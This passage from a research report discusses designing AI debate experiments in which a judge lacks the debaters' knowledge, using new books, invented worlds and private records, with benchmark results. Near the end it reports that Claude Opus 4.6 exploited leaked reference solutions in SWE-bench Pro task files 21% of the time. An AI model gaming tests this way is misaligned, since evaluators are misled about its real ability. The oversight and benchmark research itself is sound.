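Models saw the whole book and one claim at a time. They scored only if they judged both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. It was right on about 77% of single claims, while second readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels they checked. These 2024 results are weak evidence of what current models can do with a whole book, but they show why an experiment needs to measure its informed judge's accuracy, since debate has a smaller gap to close if that judge also performs poorly.

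Another result suggests how well a judge might do from quotations alone. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o only passages that a keyword search had found in the book, each about 285 words long. On pairs that required reasoning about the whole book, it scored 25.9% with five passages, about the same as guessing, and 41.4% with 50. On pairs that one or two sentences could settle, it scored 46.7% with five passages and 73.3% with 50, though there were only about 15 of these pairs. A debater who knows which claim to defend should choose better passages than a keyword search. But almost half of the pairs the researchers examined required reasoning about the whole book, so an experimenter who wants quotations to settle the debates would have to select pairs that don't.

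Changing the names in an old book is a poor substitute for using a new one. When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from well-known novels, with the names changed for another benchmark, it recognized the novels and identified the changes. This also supports the suspicion that quotations can remind a judge of a book during a debate.

All of NoCha's books came out before the current models finished training, and some of its 2023 books may already have been in the training data of the models it tested. Karpinska and colleagues kept most of the claims private, partly to keep them out of training data, but reviews and plot summaries of the novels are public. The method is still useful, and a research group could repeat it with this autumn's books.

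### Fresh contests and refreshed benchmarks

Some benchmarks add or replace questions so that part of the test is always newer than the models. LiveCodeBench uses dated problems from programming contests, while LiveBench covers a wider range of tasks. FinCutBench adds a set of questions for each month, which its developers prepare in the second half of the following month.

New programming contest problems suit experiments on a skill gap, but their publication date only ensures that the judge can't have memorized the solutions. The judge must also be weaker at programming than the debaters.

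Earlier studies found that models solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems published after their training cutoffs than before, and many researchers read such drops as a sign of contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model reword 400 of the problems without changing their solutions. On the reworded problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop.

They found the same contrast with questions about mathematics and physics papers. On 1,643 questions that a model had written from the papers, eight models scored on average 2.2 percentage points higher for papers published after their training cutoffs than for earlier ones. When the models had to fill in missing words in the abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, usually by one to five points.

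Rewording may have stopped the models from recognizing text they had memorized. Zhang and colleagues traced which training documents most influenced OLMo 2's answers, and the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in questions but only 17.5% of model-written ones. All 40 papers in this test were in the training data, so the lack of a drop does not prove that a model hasn't read the source. Singh's models kept their advantage on paraphrased tasks, perhaps because their training had repeated each record so often. An experimenter comparing old and new material should therefore write both sets of questions the same way, and shouldn't take equal scores as proof that the judge remembers nothing.

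### News and resolved forecasts

Recent news provides many questions with checkable answers, and forecasting sites provide questions that people wrote before the outcome was known. If the question is whether a mine reopened in October, two debaters can quote news reports while the judge has only its older knowledge. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of AI forecasting, matches questions to models by excluding a question for any model whose training cutoff falls after the question opened. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs looked better at forecasting than they were.

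Questions chosen after an event can give away the answer even if the judge's training data contains nothing about the event. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Given that the question was settled by 2025, a model can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another give away the answer in this way.

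Questions written from news reports have a related problem. Reporters write about things that happen, so the question itself can suggest the answer. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this unless it had happened. Even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. A debate question needs two answers that would both have seemed worth asking about beforehand, as when two bidders compete for a contract.

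A search engine restricted by date can still return later information. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Search engines also use later information to rank old pages. It is fine for debaters to see such pages, but a judge that is supposed to know nothing after its cutoff needs either no search or a fixed archive of older documents.

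### What the judge can still guess

Articles published after the judge was trained can still report older facts. Pęzik and colleagues had a model write 8,415 questions from news articles and kept about a fifth after checking them by hand. The rejected questions included which horse won the previous year's Grand National and when Rosh Hashanah would begin. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) avoided old facts in *FICTIONALQA* by inventing the events.

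Continuing events are also easy to guess. In Qian and colleagues' data, last month's value was enough to pick the right answer for 47% of the numerical questions, and the Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged in 78% of months. A judge whose training data covers the situation at its cutoff can score well on later months without new information.

A judge can guess some facts about a new novel from what it knows of other fiction. One of NoCha's books, *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, is a sequel, so a judge that knows the first novel already knows the narrator and his habits. A judge can also guess that the first suspect in a detective novel is innocent. On NoCha, the commercial models did best on historical novels (56.4%), worse on contemporary ones (46.8%) and worst on speculative ones (38.8%). Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use more of their general knowledge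 when a story takes place in the real world. The speculative novels were also longer, which could also explain the lower score. If Karpinska and colleagues are right, a blind judge should find it harder to guess answers about new science fiction.

A judge may also hold an outdated belief rather than no belief at all. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the date of George Foreman's death, might answer that he is still alive. On some questions, such a judge's blind accuracy may be well below 50%. Its outdated beliefs are a more natural version of the false beliefs that Carro and colleagues assigned to their judges, because the model really lacks the correction. Experimenters should report these questions separately from those about people and events the judge has no information about. They should also give the judge today's date, so that it doesn't reject an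 event because it seems to lie in the future.

### Comparing matched old and new stories

New stories can also show how much of a judge's score on old ones comes from memory. The experimenter needs two sets of stories of the same kind and length, with equally difficult questions. One set comes from before the judge's training and the other from after its release. If the judge can guess equally well in both sets, its blind accuracy on the new stories, *b*<sub>new</sub>, measures guessing alone. The earlier formula for blind accuracy then gives the share of old answers it remembers:

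$$m = \frac{b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}}}{1-b_{\text{new}}}.$$

If the judge scores 67% on the old stories and 60% on the new ones, it has memorized an estimated 17.5% of the old answers. With 500 questions in each set, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 31%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 3,700 questions per set, and more if several questions are about the same story.

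Running debates on both sets can test whether quotations help the judge recall stories from its training. Suppose accuracy after debate is 80% on the old stories and 72% on the new ones. The same formula then gives 28.6%. If that is clearly higher than the 17.5% from the blind scores, and both sets are equally hard to debate, the quotations probably helped the judge recall answers that it could not recall from the questions alone.

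GSM1k is a precedent for the comparison. It is a new set of school arithmetic problems written to match an older public set. Bommarito (2026) notes in *SHELF* that some models scored up to eight points lower on the new set than on the old one.

The hard part is making the sets equally difficult. Last month's science fiction is a poor match for stories from the 1950s, a problem the probability-based tests share. Stories from the same magazines, published just before and just after the judge was trained, would match better. But the older ones would have been online only briefly before training, so the result would be weak evidence of how well the judge remembers the QuALITY stories.

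Li and colleagues used an older model to separate the effects of missing knowledge and harder questions. They asked several models for companies' quarterly earnings per share, and compared their accuracy on figures published before each model's knowledge began to fade and after its knowledge boundary. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 29.7%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, which is too old to know either period, fell by almost as much. Subtracting that fall left only 0.7 points to attribute to Haiku's missing knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell 56 points, from 87.3% to 31.3%, and 46.7 of those points remained after the same correction.

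### Using an older judge

An experimenter can also create a time gap without hiding any text, by pairing a newer debater with an older judge. If the debater learned about an event in training and the judge's training ended before the event happened, the knowledge gap is real. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3% on earnings, which shows that a debater can know such facts well.

The debater's knowledge has to extend well past the judge's. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, so as a judge it can't know about later events. But Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge starts to become sparse in that same month, so it would be an unreliable debater about the period that is certain to be new to the judge. A judge from 2024 would leave a wider period to choose material from, but it may also be worse at following arguments.

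Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a chosen date. Qian and colleagues tested such models with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 to test a model trained on historical text. Such models would have plenty to learn from a debate, but they must also be able to follow it to be useful judges.

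### New judges make the material expire

Each new judge needs newer material. Stories from January 2026 are certain to be new to Claude Haiku 4.5 but not to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, the release-date rule requires stories published after early September 2026, which leaves about three months of publications in December 2026. If the experimenters put their questions and debates online, the next generation of models may train on those too.

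This makes results from different years hard to compare. If debate raises accuracy by 15 points in 2026 and by 20 in 2027, the difference could come from changes in the judge, the debaters or the stories. Researchers can keep an old judge and run it on each new set. If the debaters also stay the same, a change in the judge's scores would show whether the questions have become easier. The old judge should have open weights, because developers withdraw hosted models. Zhang and colleagues could not repeat part of the LiveCodeBench comparison because some of the original models were no longer available.

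### Where the results should apply

These experiments use real writing, and news questions can concern real disputes. The results should apply best to a supervisor who understands a subject but has missed recent developments. For example, a lawyer who hasn't read last month's ruling can judge a quotation from it because they already have the legal training.

The catalyst question is different because the judge lacks the chemistry needed to interpret the evidence. A new paper about the reaction would not create that gap in a judge that has read thousands of older chemistry papers. Pairing a newer debater with an older judge comes closer, but that judge is missing only a year or two of facts, while a layperson facing a chemist also lacks the concepts.

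## Invented worlds and generated documents

Instead of waiting for new publications, an experimenter can invent a world and generate documents about it. The judge can't have read these documents in training, and the experimenter can invent another world whenever the judge changes. Showing the documents only to the debaters creates an information gap, while training the debaters on them would create a knowledge gap.

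Researchers built FictionalQA and similar datasets to study memorization, document search and robot planning. The results show how much a model, like a judge before a debate, can work out about an invented world without reading about it, but not how well a judge does once the debate starts.

### From a table of facts to a question

The documents have to agree with one another, so it helps to settle the facts before writing them. For *MDBench*, Peper, Qiu and colleagues (2025) started with tables and had GPT-4o turn each row into a separate document. One example table lists 600 film showings in Belgium and 200 in Turkey. Adding a row with 500 more showings in Turkey gives Turkey the most, but a reader who misses that row will still think Belgium has the most.

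A debate question can use the same pattern. Suppose the invented port of Skarrow has one deep-water berth, and two ships, the *Maren* and the *Teal*, claim it on the same morning. The experimenter writes down four facts and chooses a document for each.

| Fact | Document |
|---|---|
| The berth goes to the first ship in | Notice on the quay |
| The *Maren* anchored at 06:10, the *Teal* at 06:50 | Watchman's log |
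| The clerk stamped the *Teal*'s papers at 07:15, the *Maren*'s at 07:40 | Clerk's register |
| A ship counts as "in" once the clerk has stamped its papers | Harbour bylaws |

A language model then writes the four documents, surrounding these facts with unrelated entries and regulations. The question is which ship had the right to the berth. The correct answer is the *Teal*, because the clerk stamped its papers first. The *Maren* is a plausible wrong answer, since its debater can quote the notice and the log. The *Teal*'s debater can quote the register and the bylaw. Software can confirm all four quotations, as in the QuALITY debates, so the judge only has to work out what they imply together.

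The experimenter should check that a model given just these four facts reaches the right answer, and that it can't do so reliably without the bylaw. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *NeoQA*, a set of questions about invented news, and discarded 42.5% of their questions because the model that wrote them could not answer them from the facts they were supposed to depend on. Peper and colleagues kept about 32% of their generated examples after automatic checks, and a human reviewer judged 87% of those valid.

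The last check is the blind judge, which should score 50%. With 400 questions, the margin of error is about five points, so this check can't distinguish pure guessing from a small advantage. A safer method is to build every world twice. In the second version of Skarrow, the bylaw says that a ship is "in" once it drops anchor, and everything else stays the same. The *Maren* is now the right answer. If a blind judge chooses the *Teal* with probability *q*, its average accuracy over the two versions is

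$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This holds however well the judge guesses. A judge that has seen many puzzles may expect a catch and choose the ship that arrived second, but this gives it no advantage across both versions because the second version has no catch. Only the bylaw differs between them, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the bylaw or from how the debaters argue about it.

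### How researchers have built invented material

For FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 short premises, each based on a year and a few random words, with instructions to avoid science fiction. The model expanded each premise into a fact sheet of people, places, dates and reasons. It then wrote 15 documents from each sheet, including news articles, social media feeds and company manuals, and wrote five questions from each document. The researchers tested GPT-4o on all 7,500 questions without the documents. They removed the questions it could answer and exact duplicates, leaving 3,036.

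Glockner and colleagues wanted events that follow from one another as they do in the news. GPT-4o wrote 15 timelines of ten events each, such as a sourcing scandal at a company called Amber Glaze Delights, and 1,800 articles about them. To prevent the model from retelling real events under new names, the researchers compared the names with Wikipedia, had the model propose several incompatible next events, and chose one at random.

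In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built FictionalHot by sampling a tenth of the questions in seven public test sets and having GPT-5 replace the real names with invented ones. Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote encyclopedia articles that gave the invented people new facts, and the researchers added the articles to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Without any documents, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected answer to 0.1% of the new questions, compared with 40.8% on TriviaQA, one of the original sets.

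*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 "contexts" written by specialists, each a body of text with several tasks that depend on it. One context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents, and others describe new programming languages. Other contexts alter real facts or use obscure and recent sources. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work, or roughly 10,000 hours for the whole set. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks when given the context and 0.9% of a 1,000-task sample without it.

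In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) invented a physics for robots that have to handle objects in a safe order. GPT-4.1 generated about 342,000 tokens of text on how objects of different colours, shapes, sizes and textures affect one another. Red objects, for instance, have a "Rubescent Decay Field". The test has 500 four-option questions about these rules and 253 scenes in which a model has to put the objects in order.

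### What a blind judge can still guess

Several models did much better than chance on multiple-choice questions about worlds they had never read about.

| Questions | Written by | Answered by | Score without documents (chance is 25%) | Rough equivalent with two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FictionalQA | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 54% |
| NeoQA, days between events | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.4% | 50% |
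| NeoQA, linking two facts | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 53.6% | 69% |
| ORDER | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 56% |
| ORDER | GPT-4.1 | Mistral 7B | 48.9% | 66% |
| ORDER | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 71% |
| ORDER | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 80% |

The last column assumes, as the earlier estimate for GPT-4 on QuALITY did, that a model answers some questions reliably and picks at random on the rest. By this estimate, GPT-4 Turbo would guess better about invented news than it did about the real stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where it scored 48%. A model can't remember invented facts, but they can be easier to guess than the facts of a well-chosen old story.

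One reason is that language models tend to invent what other language models expect. Glockner and colleagues reviewed the questions that GPT-4 Turbo had answered correctly and found no obvious giveaways. They suspect the model benefited because a similar model had written the text. In one of their articles, a blogger doubts whether a new certification scheme is robust enough to address systemic problems. A model writing such an article would naturally choose this doubt, and so would a model guessing what the article says. The number of days between two events has no such natural value, and GPT-4 Turbo scored at chance on those questions.

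Names are also predictable. FictionalQA has an entrepreneur called Lila Sorvino, and one of the wrong options for the question about her is Dr. Lila Harrington. A different OpenAI model generated the name Lila Starling for FictionalHot. Experimenters can avoid this predictability by drawing names, numbers and plot events at random and having the model write only the prose. Choosing at random among model-proposed events, as in NeoQA, is a weaker safeguard because the model would rate any of them as plausible.

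A judge from the same family as the generator is probably the worst choice, though the evidence is indirect. GPT-4.1 did best on the rules it had written, but it was also the most capable model that Sathi and Tiwari tested. Qwen3-4B, a small model from another developer, still scored 57%. Choosing a judge from another developer may therefore reduce the problem without solving it.

The wrong options can also reveal the answer. On ORDER's multiple-choice questions about the safe order of objects, GPT-4.1 got 70.8% right without the rules. When it had to write out an order itself, it did worse than random. Its own ideas about the order were evidently no help, so the options probably contained clues.

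In FictionalQA, the cause is how the wrong options were chosen. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took them from the answers to other questions, using a small model to pick ones that fitted grammatically. For the question of who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, the options are Thomas Bright, "tie", "Western and Eastern", and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". The researchers later gave another model the documents and had it write new wrong options. In the Skarrow example, both options are ships from the documents, and each is right in one version.

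The near-zero scores on CL-bench and FictionalHot are not necessarily better evidence of ignorance, because these sets require a model to write an answer, which is harder than choosing between two. FictionalHot also accepts only an exact match. A single search of the documents raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only to 1.2%, so the low blind score is weak evidence of how much the documents add.

CL-bench tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and a model fails a task if it misses any of them. A model with an independent 75% chance of meeting each of 16 requirements would solve about 1% of the tasks. Many requirements also have little to do with facts. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified 55.4% of them as tests of local rules and formats, such as whether a log entry contains a prescribed warning, and 22.6% as tests of content. Without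 the context, a judge can't know the wording of the warning, but it may still guess correctly which party should win a lawsuit. Experimenters who turn these tasks into two-option debate questions therefore need to measure the blind score again.

One weakness of renaming is that it keeps the structure of the original. By design, GPT-5 preserved the reasoning in each FictionalHot question. A judge might recognize a famous singer's career under another name, just as GPT-4 Turbo recognized novels with changed names in Karpinska and colleagues' work. Since FictionalHot also changes the facts, recognizing the original could lead the judge to the wrong answer, especially if the real fact is one of the options.

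### What happens once the material is public

Invented documents can enter training data as soon as researchers publish them. FictionalQA is free to download. Glockner and colleagues released NeoQA under a licence that forbids altered versions. The release is encrypted, which keeps web crawlers from reading it, but crawlers could read any decrypted copy posted online.

In *SHELF*, which tests models on generated library documents, Bommarito argues that synthetic generation protects against contamination less than its defenders often claim. A search for matching phrases won't reveal that a model has trained on a reworded copy of a test. Model-written text also introduces distortions. Bommarito cites research in which search models ranked such text above equivalent human writing. In another study, model-written versions of two reading tests met the same guidelines as the human-written originals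 but were easier for models. Bommarito claims protection for SHELF only when a model's training ended before the documents were generated.

New documents may not fully restore a judge's ignorance if they come from the same generator as documents it has already trained on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two-thirds of the FictionalQA events, mixed with ordinary web text. Its accuracy on questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%, and its accuracy on the events it had not trained on rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%.

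The model had apparently learned what answers in this set tend to look like. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, and the untrained model often chose it. The model got 183 questions about unseen events right only after training, and it had previously chosen "Western and Eastern" on 54 of them. A judge trained on one published set may therefore guess better on the next, even though every event in it is new.

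Varying the generator and the way questions are written should make it harder for a judge to guess answers from the generator's habits. The most tightly controlled part of SHELF spreads the writing across 15 models from 11 laboratories, so no single model's habits dominate. For debates, building each world in two versions gives stronger protection, because the judge can't use the generator's habits to work out which version it is in.

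### Invented facts that contradict real ones

The rules of Skarrow don't contradict the judge's prior knowledge, but a document would if it gave water's boiling point at sea level as 60°C or moved a real battle to another century. CL-bench includes changes of this kind, and Peper and colleagues allowed them in MDBench so that models could not rely on prior knowledge of the real tables.

The ordering task in ORDER shows how such a conflict affects a blind judge. The score is the share of object pairs that a model puts in the right order, so each pair amounts to a two-choice question. Without the rules, GPT-4.1 scored 44.1% on 70 scenes and 41.5% on the other 183, the second significantly below chance. Sathi and Tiwari conclude that the model's expectations from the real world conflict with the invented physics.

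When the invented facts in a debate contradict real ones, the judge starts with a true belief, so a judge that refuses to accept that water boils at 60°C may be reasoning well. Its verdict is as hard to interpret as the verdicts of the judges Carro and colleagues assigned false beliefs to.

A judge that isn't guessing can also score 50% blind when contradictory questions are mixed with ordinary ones, as happened with those assigned beliefs. The paired versions of Skarrow could hide a strong expectation in the same way, because a judge that is certain of one answer is right in one version and wrong in the other. Experimenters should therefore record how confident the blind judge is and report contradictory questions as a separate condition. That condition can help test whether debate can overturn a firm belief, but it doesn't represent a judge that only lacks information.

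### What a judge without background knowledge can tell us

In an invented world, the experimenter can start the judge with none, two or all four of the facts about Skarrow, and so measure how the benefit of debate changes with the size of the knowledge gap. The experimenter also knows the true facts exactly, because they are in the table, but the documents can contain errors or leave facts unclear. When three people checked a sample of NeoQA's questions, their majority verdict matched the official answer 94% of the time, so even a judge with every document might not reach 100%.

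The main objection is that the judge has too little background knowledge. A person following the dispute about the catalyst may know no chemistry, but they can test a debater's claims against what they do know, such as that platinum is expensive and that factories try to avoid poisonous gases. A judge can still draw on what it knows about ships and paperwork in Skarrow, but in a world of Rubescent Decay Fields it can do little except compare the quotations with one another.

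Without such knowledge, a judge may believe whatever it reads. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from encyclopedias to fan fiction. They gave models one unreliable source among 15 irrelevant pages, asked for a figure that only this source contained, and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. Every model repeated unreliable information more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. The models did much better when a reliable source contradicted the unreliable one.

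The first situation resembles consultancy and the second resembles debate. An invented world may therefore exaggerate debate's advantage over consultancy, because a judge who knows something about the subject could reject a consultant's false claim without hearing an opponent. The evidence is only suggestive, because the single-source test had no familiar topics for comparison and so can't show how much of the credulity came from missing knowledge. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

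A lack of background knowledge could also bias results against debate. Shah and colleagues cite an argument by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of capability. If that capability includes knowledge of related subjects, a judge in a wholly unfamiliar world may fall below the minimum even if it reasons well.

Invented facts may also be too tidy to support a rich argument. The dispute in Skarrow is over once each side has quoted two documents, whereas real evidence is often partial, and experts disagree about what it means. Adding irrelevant material makes the evidence harder to find. In NeoQA, models' accuracy fell most sharply with the first 20 irrelevant articles. But the added material doesn't make the evidence harder to interpret once a debater has found it.

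The legal systems in CL-bench resemble real disputes more closely because two lawyers can disagree about which precedent applies. But the debaters have to understand this material themselves. Dou and colleagues found that most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% with contexts over 32,000. Newer models may handle long contexts better, but experimenters still need to check that the debaters can tell which side is right.

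As with QuALITY, the results should carry over best to questions that documents can settle, such as what an unfamiliar product manual or a company's internal rules require. Sathi and Tiwari meant their physics to stand in for confidential rules on handling drugs and hazardous materials. Comparisons between protocols may also carry over better than the accuracy figures. Bommarito found that models ranked similarly on generated and real library texts, although their scores differed. Those tests covered text classification and search, so they are only weak evidence that the same holds for debate.

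An experimenter could measure directly how much background knowledge matters by building two worlds with the same logical structure. One would be Skarrow, with its ships and stamps. The other would replace every ship, stamp and berth with an invented object that has no counterpart in reality. If debate helps the judge much more in Skarrow, part of that benefit depends on the judge's ordinary knowledge, and results from the second world would be a poor guide to how much debate helps supervisors who have such knowledge.

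## Private and unpublished expert material

When a debate is about an invented world, the judge has little real knowledge to test the debaters' claims against. Real specialist material that never reached the public web avoids this problem. Suppose a chemical company's laboratory notebooks record a trial of two catalysts, and the question is which one still worked after a month. A judge trained on published chemistry knows why catalysts fail and what they cost, but it can't know how this trial ended. The debaters can read the notebooks and quote from them. Experimenters could use unpublished research, company code or hospital records in the same way, or they could pay experts to write questions and keep the questions secret.

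### Private questions and private knowledge

To keep a judge from knowing an answer, the knowledge behind it must be private, as with the result of a company's unpublished trial. A private question isn't enough. If a chemist writes a new question about which catalyst a well-known reaction requires, no model can have memorized the question, but any model trained on the right textbook can answer it.

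GSM1k, the arithmetic set written to match the public GSM8k, shows how well models can do on questions they have never seen. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write the 1,205 problems without help from language models. Annotators trying to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, when chance would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder. The drop of up to eight points mentioned earlier affected only some models, and the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost six points, solved more than half of the new problems. Memorized GSM8k problems probably explain some of the losses, although *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the comparison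 doesn't rule out every other explanation.

*AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy with 30 public and 112 secret questions. Overall, 28 models got 68.3% of the public questions right and 72.0% of the secret ones. The secret questions may have been easier, but keeping them secret didn't make the models ignorant of the policy.

For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians wrote new research-level questions under a rule that no solution could rely on an unpublished proof. Many would have preferred to write about their current research. The rule makes sense for a benchmark because outsiders need to check the answers, but it excludes the unpublished material a debate experimenter would want.

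Unpublished mathematical results may not create a knowledge gap, because a strong model can work them out for itself. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training study solved about two-thirds of the study's unpublished problems. A judge cannot be certain of an experimental result, such as which catalyst lasted a month, by reasoning alone, though it may guess well.

### How GPQA's writers made questions hard to look up

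GPQA was meant to create a gap through difficulty instead of secrecy, with biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists could answer and other skilled people could not, even with the web. David Rein, GPQA's lead author, describes the checks in a post for NYU. Two other experts in the field answered each four-option question, with one round of revision between them. Three non-experts also tried each question and spent over 35 minutes on it on average, partly because they could earn large bonuses for right answers.

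The checking experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, they acknowledged they had made a mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%. The non-experts scored 34%, and guessing would give 25%.

Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. To qualify, a question needed correct answers from two experts, or from one if the other had made a clear mistake. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, at most one of the three non-experts could have answered it correctly, so non-experts can't have scored above 33.3% on Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives Diamond scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but these figures must come from a larger set. Rein gives the 65% for the full set.

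The selection rule also makes the non-experts look more ignorant than they were. If all three guess at random, a question has an 84% chance of passing, and their average score on the questions that pass is 17%. A new group of guessers would score 25% on the same questions. The same problem arises when an experimenter removes every question a blind judge gets right and then reuses that judge's answers to the remaining questions as the baseline.

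### From debaters who knew too little to judges who know too much

When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on it, according to *FrontierScience* (2026). By the rough conversion used earlier, that is about 59% with two answer options, which leaves plenty of room for a debate to help. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA because their AI judge could already answer more than 70% of the questions in the other public sets they had used. They observed that the debaters knew too little to argue well, but they call this anecdotal and suggest trying GPQA again with stronger models.

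The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, which included graduate-level science questions, may have had the same problem. They were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one version of which scored 58.3% on Diamond in Vals AI's testing. Stronger models are now available to use as debaters, but also as judges.

| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond, four options | Rough equivalent with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
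| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 44.2% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 50.3% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2025 | 68.9% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 85.6% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 87.9% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 91.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 95.2% | 97% |

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. The best GPQA score that Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Luna would be a natural choice of cheap judge because it costs about a twentieth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trails Sol by only 3.5 points.

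These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from learning science and how much from memorizing GPQA, which has been public since 2023. The distinction hardly matters for a debate experiment, because the judge knows the answers either way. An experimenter could use GPT-5.6 Sol as the debater and GPT-4o mini as the judge, which would give a gap of 51 points. But the older model also reasons less well, so if debate failed to help it, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the debate was uninformative or the judge couldn't follow it.

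A usable gap needs debaters who know the answer and a judge who doesn't know it but can follow an argument. GPQA has not provided this gap, because the models of 2023 didn't know the answers well enough to be the debaters and those of 2026 know them too well to be the judge. Private records can provide it with current models, because the debaters can learn the answers from the records.

### Public and private code

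SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark from the data company Scale AI, contains both private questions and private material. Each task gives a model a codebase and a description of a fault to fix or a feature to add, and the model's changes must pass a set of tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the 1,865 tasks into three sets. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects. Another 858 tasks are secret, but their code comes from 12 other open-source projects, so models may have trained on it. The last 276 tasks use private code that Scale bought from 18 startups.

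Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that, at the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the startup tasks, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. Deng and colleagues report a much larger drop for GPT-5, from 41.8% to 15.7%. Part of that drop probably comes from the test conditions, since Scale limited some models to 50 turns and others to 250.

The AI company Morph has republished Scale's results for newer models. These four ran both sets with the same software for editing files and running commands:

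| Model | Public tasks | Startup tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 points |

The margin of error on each difference is six to seven points, so the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 could be chance. The public scores may also be too high. Morph describes a March 2026 report that the task files included the project's full history, which contained the reference solution. In 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this 21% of the time. Anyone who gives debaters a company's files should check for the same kind of leak.

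*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes to measure how much a public score overstates a model's ability with

$$\text{inflation gap} = \text{score on public set} - \text{score on matched control},$$

where the matched control is a set of unreleased tasks of the same difficulty. The startup tasks don't meet this condition. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of commercial code, and unfamiliarity may also contribute. Scale's 858 secret open-source tasks would be a better control, because Scale chose them to mirror the public set, but it doesn't publish those results on its leaderboards.

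The models could read the startup code while they worked, and the best of them solved half of the tasks even though the code was new to them. So a judge that can read private code does not stay ignorant of it for long. To create an information gap, the experimenter has to withhold the code from the judge and ask about something specific to it. If a startup wrote the payment program from the earlier example, the question might be whether a refund of €600 needs a second approval. One debater could quote the rule that requires it, and the other could quote an exception for returning customers. A judge without the code might still guess the answer from common business practice.

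### When the official answer may be wrong

GPQA's 74% agreement means that up to 26% of the questions in the full set may have a wrong or disputed answer. Rein expects the rate in Diamond to be much lower, though not zero. Software tasks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

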